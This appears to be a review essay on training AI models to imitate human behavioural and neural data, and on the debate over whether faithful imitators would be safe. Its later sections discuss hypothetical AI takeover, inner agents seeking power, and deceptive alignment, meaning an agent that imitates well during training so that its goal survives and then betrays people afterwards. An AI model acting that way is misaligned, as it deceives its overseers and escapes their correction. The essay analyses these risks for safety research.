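# Human-like agents from training on human behavioural and neural data

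## What it means to train a model on records of people

Imitation learning trains an AI model by example. Developers collect records of what people did, pair each action with the situation that the person was in, and adjust the model until it responds as a person would in the same situation. Engineers used the method to steer vehicles in the 1980s. It is also the first stage in building today's large language models, which learn to imitate human writers by predicting the next word of their text.

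Researchers disagree about what an imitator acquires from training on records of people. It may acquire human-like goals, or human-like dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in a certain way across situations, such as caution, loyalty or a wish for power. Or it may only learn to predict people, without acquiring either.

### The records

The most direct records are of actions. Psych-101, a collection of psychological experiments, holds 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 participants. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) trains a series of small models on it. Each entry is a plain-English transcript of one person's session. In one task, the participant sees a small white triangle, presses R, learns that R was the correct category, and goes on to a big white square. The model reads the transcript up to some point and predicts the participant's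 next key press. Centaur, a language model with 70 billion parameters, learned from the same collection.

Recordings of computer use are much denser. For *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026), Yue, Salia and colleagues had experienced players record more than 8,300 hours of 3D video games, capturing the screen, keys and mouse twenty times a second. Most internet video has no record of which keys were pressed, but software can often infer them. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes using this method to train FDM-1, which predicts the next key press or mouse movement. The company first trained a separate model on 40,000 hours of labelled recordings to infer actions from the screen (if a "K" appears, somebody probably pressed K). That model then labelled 11 million hours of video, part of which was used to train FDM-1. Employers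 can also collect such data from their own staff. Meta announced in April 2026 that it would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its models, as Toohey reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026).

Online activity, such as posts, messages and likes, is the second kind of record. HumanLLM, one of the models that Oh and Gobet survey, learned from social media, and ordinary language models learn from a lot of the same material along with the rest of the web. These records are plentiful but incomplete. A post shows what somebody decided to publish but not the drafts they deleted, and a like records one click, usually without what else was on the screen.

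Neural data, the third kind, are recordings of brain activity. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a model from a team at Meta that predicts the brain's response to a new video, sound or text. The team trained it on about 450 hours of recordings from 25 people who watched videos or listened to podcasts, then tested it on another 666 hours from 695 other people. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. fMRI covers the whole brain in fine spatial detail, but it is slow, and the person has to lie still in a scanner. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. It is fast, cheap and portable, but poor at locating where a signal came from. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields as quickly as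 EEG and with better spatial detail, but it costs more. Electrodes implanted on the surface of the brain are fast and precise, but they require surgery. Researchers often add eye tracking, which logs where a person looks. This is strictly a record of behaviour, but it captures shifts of attention that the person would never report.

In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) argues for training on brain recordings, treating a person's observable actions as a projection of their brain activity. Everything people write or do begins in the brain, so a brain recording might hold information about how they reached a choice that the choice itself leaves out. Noise may obscure some of this information, and Donoso concedes that the data are noisy and differ a good deal between people.

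### Behavioural cloning and log loss

The simplest way to train an imitator is behavioural cloning: predict the recorded human action from the recorded situation. The model assigns a probability to each available action, and training penalises it according to the probability it gave to the action the human actually took. The usual penalty is log loss, also known as cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Over N recorded actions the average is

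L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the situation and aᵢ is what the person did in it. An action that the model was certain of costs nothing. The cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Suppose a person faces the same choice ten times and picks A seven times and B three times. Four models that assign different probabilities to A would score as follows.

| Probability given to A | Loss when the person picks A | Loss when the person picks B | Average over the ten trials |
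|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

Log loss is lowest when the model assigns A a probability of exactly 70%. A model that assigns 99% does slightly better on the seven trials where the person chose A but incurs a much larger loss on the other three, so it does worse overall than a model that always assigns 50%. This holds even if A is plainly the right answer and B is a slip. Log loss doesn't measure whether the person chose well, so training favours a model that reproduces human inconsistency, including lapses.

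If the 70% model acts by drawing from its own probabilities, it will agree with the person on only 58% of trials (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a model that always picked A would agree on 70%. The 70% model still gets the better log loss, because it matches the person's pattern of behaviour. No model that sees only the trial itself can get a log loss below 0.61. Psychologists call such a limit the noise ceiling, the best prediction that the randomness in people's responses allows.

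What a clone learns depends on which parts of the record count towards the loss. Oh and Gobet count only the participants' responses, so their models are not trained to predict the experimenter's instructions. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, includes the teacher's written reasoning in the loss by default. Every fragment of text then has equal weight, whether it is part of the action or filler before it.

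### What comes before and after

Developers usually combine cloning with other training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a language model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as Psych-101. Reinforcement learning then makes actions followed by high reward more likely, whether or not they match the human records. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used a similar sequence to train a model to play Minecraft. The model first learned general habits of play from online videos. Fine-tuning by imitation and by reinforcement learning then enabled it to do tasks that it could not learn by reinforcement learning from scratch. Reinforcement learning can produce superhuman play, but, as *Pixels to Play* (2025) notes, often in a style markedly unlike a human's.

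### Why small errors accumulate

During cloning, the model always predicts from a situation that a human got into. Once it acts for itself, its own actions help determine the next situation. A cloned driver that drifts slightly towards the kerb sees a view of the road that careful drivers rarely recorded. Situations like this, which are unlike those in the training data, are called out of distribution. The model is more likely to err there, and its errors make the next view even less like the training data. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) traces the first observation of this loop to work from 1989.

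*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on the mistakes of a model that imitates a human expert. If the model errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert encounters, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of acting alone. At each step there is a chance of about ε that the model errs and enters a situation unlike those the expert encountered, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, independent errors would add up to 0.1 mistakes on average. If the first error makes every later step wrong, the average is about five, and the bound is ten.

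That is a worst case, and how close a real system comes to it depends on the kind of action. For discrete actions, such as words or chess moves, errors grow at most polynomially with the number of steps, and in some settings training on log loss removes that growth, according to the theory reviewed by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025). Their own result is that for continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, the errors of a simple, smooth imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where small disturbances die out by themselves. The problem is therefore likely to be worse for robots than for chatbots, but *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* applies the quadratic argument to language-model agents that work from their own earlier text.

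As a remedy, Ross and colleagues propose letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and adding the answers to the training data. Under suitable conditions, mistakes then grow only in proportion to T. Yue and colleagues did something similar with their games. A person watched the model play, took over when it got stuck, and then handed control back. These corrections made up less than 1% of the labelled data.

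A situation can be outside a model's training distribution even when it looks familiar to a person. Yue and colleagues traced part of a gap between test scores and live play to two image-resizing functions whose results people could not tell apart by eye. Standard Intelligence cut the delay between screen and action to 11 milliseconds because FDM-1's training data contained no lag.

### Three senses of "human-like"

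Calling a model human-like can mean that it gives the same outputs as a person, reaches them by the same inner process, or has the same goals. Cloning directly trains only the outputs.

An example that Yue and colleagues borrow from earlier work shows that a model can match a person's recorded actions closely without learning the reasons for them. Suppose that the recordings of a human driver include a light that comes on whenever she brakes. A model can learn to brake when the light is on. It then matches her on nearly every frame, except at the instant braking starts, so its average loss is low. But she braked because a child stepped into the road and she did not want to hit him, and nothing in the model corresponds to the child or to that wish. When the model drives by itself, the light stays off, so it never brakes.

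One could object that the outputs were never really the same, since they came apart as soon as the model took the wheel. Consider, then, two cashiers whose tills always balance, one because she is honest and the other because he knows about the camera. Any amount of footage from that shop fits both. They differ only in what they would do with the camera off, a situation that the records do not contain. (The senses come apart in the other direction too: a novice and a grandmaster both want to win, and they play very different moves.)

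Marr's levels are a related vocabulary from neuroscience. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) uses them to sort proposals for learning from the brain. The computational level is the task a system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. The claim that a model and a person share a process is about the algorithmic level or below. A good prediction score does not establish that claim, because two systems can solve the same task by different procedures. Oh and Gobet say their own models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated".

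The gap between imitating behaviour and reproducing the process behind it may narrow with scale. Yue and colleagues found that larger models trained on more gameplay relied more consistently on the cues that actually called for an action. This is some evidence that, at least in games, better imitation comes with a better underlying process. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a model can respond to the right cue without wanting anything.

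### People in general, one person, one brain

It also matters whose behaviour the model imitates. If the earlier model that gives A a 70% probability was trained on one choice from each of ten people, they might all be undecided but lean towards A, or seven might always pick A and three always B. The loss on a single trial is 0.61 either way, so a model of people in general can be accurate about a group and wrong about everyone in it. TRIBE v2 shows something like this with brain scans. For people who were not in its training data, it predicted the group's average response better than most individuals' own scans did, but it needed further training on a person's data to capture what was particular to them.

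A digital twin is a model meant to answer or act as one particular living person would. (Neuroscientists also use the term for a model of part of a brain.) The line between a twin and a general imitator is blurry in practice. A model that reads somebody's earlier choices before predicting the next one, as the models trained on Psych-101 do, is already adapting to that person. Most chatbots are far from being twins. Donoso observes that general-purpose models are not designed to copy any particular brain and seem to simulate an idealised human who is very knowledgeable and always helpful.

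Whole brain emulation instead aims to build a computer copy of one particular brain from a detailed scan. An imitator starts from behaviour or recorded brain activity, and training settles on whatever inner workings predict it. An emulation starts from the neurons, their connections and their electrical properties, and if the copy is accurate, the behaviour follows. An accurate emulation would be human-like in all three senses, while an imitator is sure to be so only in the first, and only near its training data. Mineault and colleagues list models trained on brain activity and behaviour separately from detailed simulations built on maps of the brain's wiring. They expect a full solution by detailed simulation to be many years away. They also warn that even a copy can behave in unintended ways if it gets physical details wrong or receives different inputs from the original.

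### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about what happens inside a network as it gets better at predicting people. Some think the most efficient way to predict a human choice is to reproduce something like the human process and the motives behind it, while others think cues and statistical regularities are enough. Those who expect human motives to carry over also disagree about whether to welcome them. Some hope that a faithful imitator would be about as safe as the people it copies. Others fear a very capable system that shares people's tendencies to lie, form factions and seek power.

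Other disagreements are more empirical. One is whether what an imitator has learned generalizes out of distribution and persists through reinforcement learning that rewards success over resemblance to people. Another, for models of a single person, is whether anyone's records contain enough information to predict what that person would do next.

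## The view that a faithful imitator of people would be safe, and the objections

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025, *AI Magazine*) makes the fullest case that imitators are a comparatively safe kind of AI. Cohen and Hutter argue only that a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. Such an imitator might still lie, steal or bully, since people do.

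No human, they point out, has ever gained total control over humanity. If somebody did, very few people would go on to accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one. More training should make this less likely, because training pushes the model towards behaviour that nobody can distinguish from a person's. Anyone who expects the opposite, they conclude, has to justify every step with great care. (People's records can't show what they would do if they suddenly had unlimited power, which is a separate worry.)

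Cole Wyeth, who writes on AI safety, makes the more ambitious claim that imitation may be the easiest way to build an AI that shares somebody's values. Developers normally have to get such a system to represent the person in enough detail to capture their values, and then make it care about those values, which is surprisingly hard to get exactly right. A faithful imitator needs only the representation, because a model of the person already contains their values, and running it pursues them as the person would. Wyeth doesn't think this is easy, because the model has to keep acting as the person would in new situations and over long periods. It also can't contain an inner optimiser (a part of the network that itself searches for actions serving some goal) with aims other than the person's. But he thinks that other approaches to alignment have to solve much the same problem implicitly.

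Wyeth's argument depends heavily on the imitation being faithful. The cloned driver that learned to brake in response to the brake light has none of the values of the human it imitated.

Cohen and Hutter's argument requires only that the model behave as people do, whether or not it shares anybody's values. They do assume that an advanced imitator will be accurate, and in robotics this has been hard to achieve. In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) found that behavioural cloning still fell short of their own method even after they gave it five to ten times as many demonstrations. Their method learns to predict the consequences of actions and to score outcomes, so after a mistake it can plan its way back to what the expert would have achieved. It recovers better than a clone, but it isn't a pure imitator, because it contains a planner with a learned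 goal.

An inaccurate imitator is not necessarily dangerous, though. Taking control of humanity would require a long series of competent steps, and random errors, such as a robot dropping a cup, would not produce them. A critic therefore has to explain how an imitator could depart from human behaviour skilfully and on purpose. Cohen and Hutter restate six such explanations in their own words and reply to them.

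| Objection | How the imitator becomes dangerous | What the reply mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity of optimality | It learns ideal planning instead of human planning | The imitator's accuracy |
| Attention director | A part that steers the model's thinking seeks power in order to predict better | What that part can know, and simplicity |
| Rational subroutine | Its copy of human planning starts to act for itself | Accuracy, and the gap between making a plan and carrying it out |
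| Character destiny | It continues a story about an AI that takes over | Accuracy |
| Cartesian demon | It concludes that distant beings are generating its data | Simplicity |
| Deceptive alignment | A hidden agent imitates well during training and betrays people later | What the agent can know, and whether training would leave it intact |

### Learning to plan too well

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2019) argues that a model trained to imitate human decisions can learn to plan, because people plan. If the model is flexible and has some preference for simple explanations, it should learn a good approximation of the process behind those decisions. But it won't get the process exactly right, so it might plan towards the wrong ends. It would then be likely to seek resources and other things that help with almost any goal. Krueger's example is a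 person who plans over a limited number of steps, and an AI that infers the same planning process without the limit.

Take a café owner ordering milk. She considers how the next seven days will go and picks the order that makes the total best:

choose the action that maximises u(day 1) + u(day 2) + … + u(day 7)

where u is how well a day goes. A model could learn this rule but lose the "7". It would then give weight to the milk supply centuries from now, and buying the dairy, or controlling the government that regulates it, would start to look worthwhile. The rule without a limit is also slightly shorter, so a learner that prefers simple rules has some reason to favour it.

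Cohen and Hutter present a stronger version, in which "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". The imitator will find some recorded actions that are most simply described as optimal, and in similar situations it will do whatever is optimal, which typically includes taking control of humanity to ensure X. Krueger's post claims only that the model gets human planning slightly wrong. In a later exchange, however, he moved towards the stronger version, saying he was concerned about superhuman rather than roughly human planning because superhuman planning is presumably simpler.

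The reply is that the data would rule out a model that plans optimally. A predictor has to fit all the records, and in most of them people's actions are visibly not optimal. A model that switched to optimal planning only in a few special contexts would be more complicated than one that planned like a human throughout. Nobody has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task, so the records contain no examples of it. If a small change to the model would improve its fit, training will tend to make that change.

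An example with invented numbers shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose the unlimited rule is 20 bits shorter than the human one, and the learner halves its initial confidence in a rule for every extra bit. The learner starts out favouring the unlimited rule by about a million to one. Then the café owner closes early to go to a friend's birthday. This had a 50% chance under the human rule and a 1% chance under the unlimited rule, so the odds shift towards the human rule by a factor of 50. Four such observations would outweigh the million-to-one advantage.

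But the observations help only if the two rules disagree about them. If the records contain only milk orders, someone who plans a week ahead might place the same orders as someone who plans without limit but can't yet afford a dairy. The data then can't separate the two rules, and the learner picks the simpler one. So the reply is much stronger for an imitator trained on whole working days, or on the writing of millions of people, than for one trained on logs of a single narrow task.

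When someone made a similar reply to Krueger, he called it "a very good argument" but was unsure how decisive it was. He was thinking of a deep network that might learn in sudden insights. It could first discover planning in general, and only later learn the limits and shortcuts that make planning human, so it might be dangerous in between. That danger seems limited if developers deploy only the finished model, since a half-trained network normally has no way to act on anything. It is more serious if the network never learns those limits and shortcuts for situations that are rare in the data.

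His original post also lists reasons for doubt. The approximation may be good enough for its mistakes to be harmless, and developers could choose a type of model that can't plan. The person may also have had information that the model lacks, so the model's solution may look very different from the person's.

### Whether networks that imitate planners plan

Krueger's first premise is open to experiment. Much of the evidence comes from chess, where a strong engine can judge every move.

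*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes tests in which researchers overwrite part of a network's internal activity while it chooses a move. Overwriting the activity tied to the square of the player's own next move, two half-moves ahead, often made the network much less likely to find the right current move, so the network was using information about its own future move. It also represented the opponent's reply, but the tests didn't establish whether it used that information. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned habits can override look-ahead in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program.

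Leela learns from games against itself, so it doesn't show what copying people produces. The Maia networks are closer to the case in dispute because they predict the move that a human of a given rating would make, including mistakes. They do this without explicit search. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) disabled parts of Maia-3 one at a time to find where in its eight layers the computation happened. When he raised the rating setting from 700 to 2500, the computation for forks, a common tactic, moved 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper.

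A checkmate in three moves did not shift the computation in Maia-3 measurably more than a checkmate in one. If the stronger settings look further ahead, it should have. Beyond the shift for the best other move in the same position, the extra shift was 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. This is weak evidence against human-like look-ahead, because the experiment measured where computation happens and not what it computes.

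In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked what happens inside Maia-2 when it imitates a weak player. They used positions where it blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. Simple classifiers reading its internal activity detected 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96% accuracy, which hardly varied with the rating. The researchers then retrained only the final layer, separately for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Retraining on the network's highest-rated states alone still gave 80.0%.

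So Maia-2 can play like a novice while holding the information needed to play much better. This matters for Cohen and Hutter's argument because a network that behaves at a human level may still be capable of more. However, the concepts describe the current board, not plans over several moves, and the extra knowledge came from stronger humans in the same data. The experiment also did not find that the network was hiding anything.

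Language models imitate writers, who often have to plan ahead within a sentence. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied a family of models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Models that planned represented a word such as "accountant" internally before writing it, and this representation caused them to write "an" instead of "a". This ability increased with model size. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found that representations suited to planning emerge with scale, though their strength and location varied considerably between model families.

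*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) examines in theory how far ahead a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, could look. It describes a way for a transformer with k layers to search a branching set of paths while looking 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, and proves that training on suitable written-out searches can find this method. That is three steps with four layers and 129 with ten. The horizon grows quickly with depth but is finite, so to plan for centuries a model would probably have to summarise heavily or write out its reasoning as it went.

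These results partly support Krueger's premise. Networks trained on the output of planners sometimes plan, and larger ones plan more. But the planning researchers have found is short and patchy, and none of it looks like a human planning process with its limits removed. The evidence is at least as good for agents that never imitated anyone. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports internal planning in networks that learned a box-pushing puzzle from reward alone.

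### An agent inside the predictor

An imitator could contain an optimiser for either of two reasons. People plan, so a model of people may plan as they do. Or predicting people may itself be a hard problem, which the network solves by searching for a good prediction, and the goal of that search would not be a human one. Some researchers expect such searches to appear as models improve. A model might search through the ways that people reason and pick whichever best fits the case, instead of storing every human habit. Others reply that today's language models look like copies of human planners, because getting them to plan is much easier when they imitate a person who plans than when they are given a prediction task that requires planning.

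The attention director objection concerns the non-human kind of search. Predicting well sometimes requires deciding what to attend to and what to think about next. The part of the model that makes these decisions must have accurate prediction as its goal. Most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources, so this part will seek control.

Cohen and Hutter trace the argument to *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The essay is about a different system, a superintelligence that only answers questions. People had suggested that such a system would be safe because it wouldn't need goals. Yudkowsky answered that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think", and that any optimisation powerful enough to produce superintelligent answers is frightening to be around. A comment under the essay describes a hypothetical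 system closer to an imitator, a program that searches for the algorithm that best predicts its future input and settles on one that predicts well because it contains a self-improving AI.

Cohen and Hutter's reply depends on what the attention director could learn about its own actions, which are choices about what to compute. Engineers build computers so that these choices have no visible effect outside the machine until the computation finishes. By then the prediction has been made, and nothing that happens afterwards matters to the goal. The director can therefore use a simple model in which its choices affect only the computation. A model in which they also affect the outside world would need an extra part that nothing in the director's experience has required.

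One could object that a good predictor of people has to understand Earth anyway, including the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter accept that it will understand Earth. But to choose between actions, an agent has to work out what would follow from each one, including those it won't take. A description of the world as it is doesn't specify how to insert those alternatives, so connecting the agent's options to the world always adds complexity.

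This argument is persuasive for a part whose only job is to improve the current prediction. Taking over the world would be a strange way to pursue such a short-term goal, since the prediction would be due long before the takeover was complete. The argument is less persuasive as a general claim about what an inner agent could know, and the deceptive alignment objection makes that claim harder to defend.

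According to the rational subroutine objection, an imitator that can simulate people working out how to reach their ends has the ability to do such reasoning itself. The part that does this reasoning will discover that controlling humans is the best way to reach its ends, and will do so. The argument comes from a 2023 post by Yudkowsky, but he makes only the first point there, writing that if you can simulate a human reasoning this way, "somewhere inside you is the ability to do math and means-end reasoning". Cohen and Hutter add the takeover in their reconstruction of the argument.

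They reply that an imitator needs to plan only as people do, which is decently but a bit lazily. They also distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. Even if the subroutine works out which emails and payments would get a batch of computers manufactured, the computers still won't be made unless something sends the emails. The subroutine's result is a set of values in memory, which the rest of the network uses to predict what a person would do.

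That is a good answer to the idea that a planning routine could take control of the model from within. It is less reassuring once somebody connects the model to a real keyboard, as the developers of computer-use models do, because the software then sends the emails that the imitated person would have sent. The remaining protection is that the plan is a human one, so the reply again depends on how accurately the model imitates people.

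### Stories and demons

Cohen and Hutter draw the character destiny objection from a 2022 story by the essayist Gwern Branwen, in which an AI takes over the world. According to this objection, a model trained on human text comes to treat its recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. It then continues the story as such stories usually go, by taking control and causing human extinction. Cohen and Hutter note that Branwen considers this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

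They reply that an imitator is unlikely to treat ordinary text as the start of such a story unless somebody deliberately prompts it to. If somebody does, it will write what a human author would write. Human authors can outline a takeover of a fictional world, but they don't know how to take over the real one, so the plan wouldn't work even if the imitator were connected to the internet.

The reply assumes that an imitator can't do what none of its sources could do, which is usually a fair assumption but has exceptions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data when they made it strongly favour its most probable moves. Different players make different mistakes, so always choosing the most popular move avoids many of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two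 other routes: drawing on whichever expert is best at the task at hand, and combining knowledge that no single expert has. It doesn't cover the discovery of entirely new skills. An imitator could therefore be somewhat more capable than anyone it learned from, but a working plan for world conquest would take more than removing people's mistakes. Smaller harms are easier, because a model playing a villain could carry out any crime that a human author knows how to describe, if it had the tools.

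The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the Cartesian demon objection in 2016. It concerns an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter ones, a weighting called the Solomonoff prior or universal prior. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of those. The beings could realise that somebody may be using programs like theirs to make predictions. They could then output data that matches human behaviour on Earth, so that the predictor gives their program more weight, and later insert a deliberate error timed to serve their interests. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that many of the programs will contain agents with preferences, and that these agents will try to influence the predictions and succeed.

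Cohen and Hutter reply that the demon explanation is not the simpler one. The beings have to pick our world out of some range of important, exploitable worlds, but a predictor could use that range directly. "This data comes from an important, exploitable world" is a shorter explanation than "beings somewhere are broadcasting data from an important, exploitable world". Specifying where on Earth the data comes from is also as hard for the beings as it is for the predictor. They add that if the demon explanation were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own lives.

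Wyeth used to dismiss the argument, but in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* he concludes that it isn't obviously flawed. The idealised predictor doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. It treats the middle of a star as no less likely a source of data than a laboratory, so it needs extra bits to specify a place where somebody is making decisions. A hypothesis in which the data comes from beings who only want to influence decision-makers avoids many of those bits, because their aim already narrows down the place. Wyeth still guesses that the problem doesn't arise in practice, because the beings' universe would have to be simple and produce life fairly early, and its inhabitants would need vast computing power and a strong wish to influence worlds they can never visit.

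A real imitator, such as a network trained on keystrokes or text, does far too little computation per prediction to simulate a universe in which a civilisation evolves. The objection is therefore best read as a warning about an idealised form of prediction.

### Deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment is harder to dismiss because it requires no other universes, only an ordinary network and an inner agent that knows its circumstances. The term comes from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. In the version about imitators, two networks fit the training data equally well, so comparing their outputs during training could not tell them apart. One predicts what a human would do and outputs that. The other contains an agent with its own goal. The agent understands that it is part of a program on a computer on Earth, that training will alter it if it imitates badly, and that its outputs will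 affect the world after training. It therefore imitates people well during training so that its goal survives, and acts on that goal afterwards.

This challenges a central assumption of the case for safety, that a dangerous imitator would be easy to tell apart from a person. The difference would be easy to see, but perhaps only when it was too late to prevent harm.

Accurate prediction on average isn't enough to exclude it either. Commenters on Wyeth's post dispute whether a limit on a predictor's total error would help. One points out that an idealised learner with a fixed computing budget can make only a limited total error compared with the best efficient program. Another replies that an inner agent with goals can wait as long as it likes before making the one false prediction that serves its goals. The arithmetic supports the second commenter. Suppose a model once gives the human's actual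 choice a one-in-a-billion chance. Its log loss for that choice is about 20.7, which raises the average over the 10.7 million choices in Psych-101 by about 0.000002.

That shows only that a hidden agent could escape notice, not why there would be one. Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper claims only that deceptive alignment might happen, and that its examples involve reinforcement learning. An agent trained on reward has to take account of the effects of its actions, whereas an imitator only has to match a record. They think people who cite the paper against imitators are applying a conclusion about reinforcement learning to imitation learning.

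Their main replies are about what the agent could know and whether it could survive. They argue, as they did for the attention director, that nothing in an imitator's training teaches an inner agent that its outputs change the world. During training, each new situation comes from the records, whatever the network predicted last time. An agent in that position could treat each prediction as its whole world. It need not believe that it will exist after the next correction, or have any view about which physical object it is.

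This fits the simplest form of behavioural cloning, but some imitators learn differently. In the corrective training that Ross and colleagues proposed, and in the similar method that Yue and colleagues used for their games, the learner's own actions help determine which situations go into the training data. This gives the network evidence that outputs like its own have consequences. Language models have a different source of information, which is the large amount people write about how developers train and deploy AI. A model has to learn what that writing says to predict it well. It could learn that such systems exist without concluding that it is one of them, and Cohen and Hutter are right that predicting human text doesn't obviously reward that conclusion, but the model has information from which it could draw it.

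Their reply about whether the agent would survive training doesn't depend on what the agent knows. To imitate well, the deceptive network must include a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the agent's only useful contribution is to approve that part's answer every time. Training should therefore, they argue, replace the agent with something simpler that always approves, or use its parameters for something more helpful, such as spotting exceptions. The agent couldn't prevent this by choosing when to approve the human answer, because that one choice gives it almost no control over how training adjusts its many parameters.

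If the agent and the imitating part instead share the same parameters, the agent's plans for after training should fade. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network trained both to identify the subject of a picture and to name the artist in a recording. If developers stop training it on recordings, its ability to name artists fades as the parameters specialise in pictures.

The Maia-2 results fit this view reasonably well. Maia-2 keeps its knowledge of strong moves when it imitates a novice, but that knowledge lowers its loss when it imitates an expert, so training favours keeping it. A secret goal that never affected a prediction would not lower the loss, so training would not favour keeping it.

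It is less clear how fast an idle agent would fade. Suppose it approves the human answer through a gate whose output is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where 1 means full approval. At x = 10 the output is about 0.99995, and only about 0.00005 of the correction that reaches the gate passes back to the agent. Training might then leave the agent almost unchanged for a long time. But many training methods also shrink every parameter slightly at each step, which would gradually wear down a part that contributed nothing. Cohen and Hutter say their own case is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on how the network is built, and they put more trust in arguments that don't.

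On balance, the two replies give good reasons to think that a deceptive agent is unlikely to develop during imitation training, but both have gaps. An experiment that looked for such agents in networks trained only to imitate would be more useful than further argument.

### Pure imitation only

The argument that imitators would be safe applies only to models that developers train solely to imitate people, and Cohen and Hutter make this distinction themselves. They consider agents that plan over the long term, such as those produced by reinforcement learning, a serious extinction risk, because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They want regulators to restrict such agents and treat imitators more lightly.

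The argument that imitators would be safe doesn't cover most systems in use. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), which Cohen and Hutter wrote with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes all the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that developers keep close to a purely predictive model, and argues that this doesn't reliably keep them safe. The safety argument also wouldn't cover a model that keeps learning from its own successes after release. It would still apply to the pretrained models that developers start from, and to systems such as Maia, which they train only on human choices.

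## Whether predicting people makes a model like them inside

Wyeth expects a faithful model of a person to contain that person's values. Whether it does depends on how a network learns to predict people well. Yudkowsky thinks the machinery that makes these predictions is quite unlike a human mind. Three researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, think a network learns to simulate many human-like characters, and that a chatbot is one of them. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as brains do, thinks such an AI wouldn't pick up human motives from human data at all, although today's language models partly do.

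### The actress and the drunks

In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that predicting text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer of "8,633 = 89 × 97" only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that has read as far as "8,633 =" has to factor the number. If the primes are large enough, multiplying them is still quick but factoring the product is practically impossible. Ordinary text, including its mistakes, can also be harder to predict than to write. A scientific paper reports results that nobody knew beforehand, and an essayist may spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict at reading speed.

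He concluded that nothing limits a predictor to the intelligence of the people it learned from. He also thought that predicting everyone is a different and harder task than being one person, so it would be surprising if a network that learned to predict everyone thought as humans do.

*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the second conclusion with an actress who studies the drunks in one bar until she can predict what each of them will say. Nobody would expect this to make her drunk. If somebody kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, as training adjusts a network, an adjustment that really made her drunk would muddle her thinking. She might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol, her predictions would get worse, and the adjuster would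 learn not to make that change again.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to anger and kindness too. They say a network trained only on humanity's kind writing might act kindly and move them to tears, but that the behaviour would come from something "that isn't very human-like at all".

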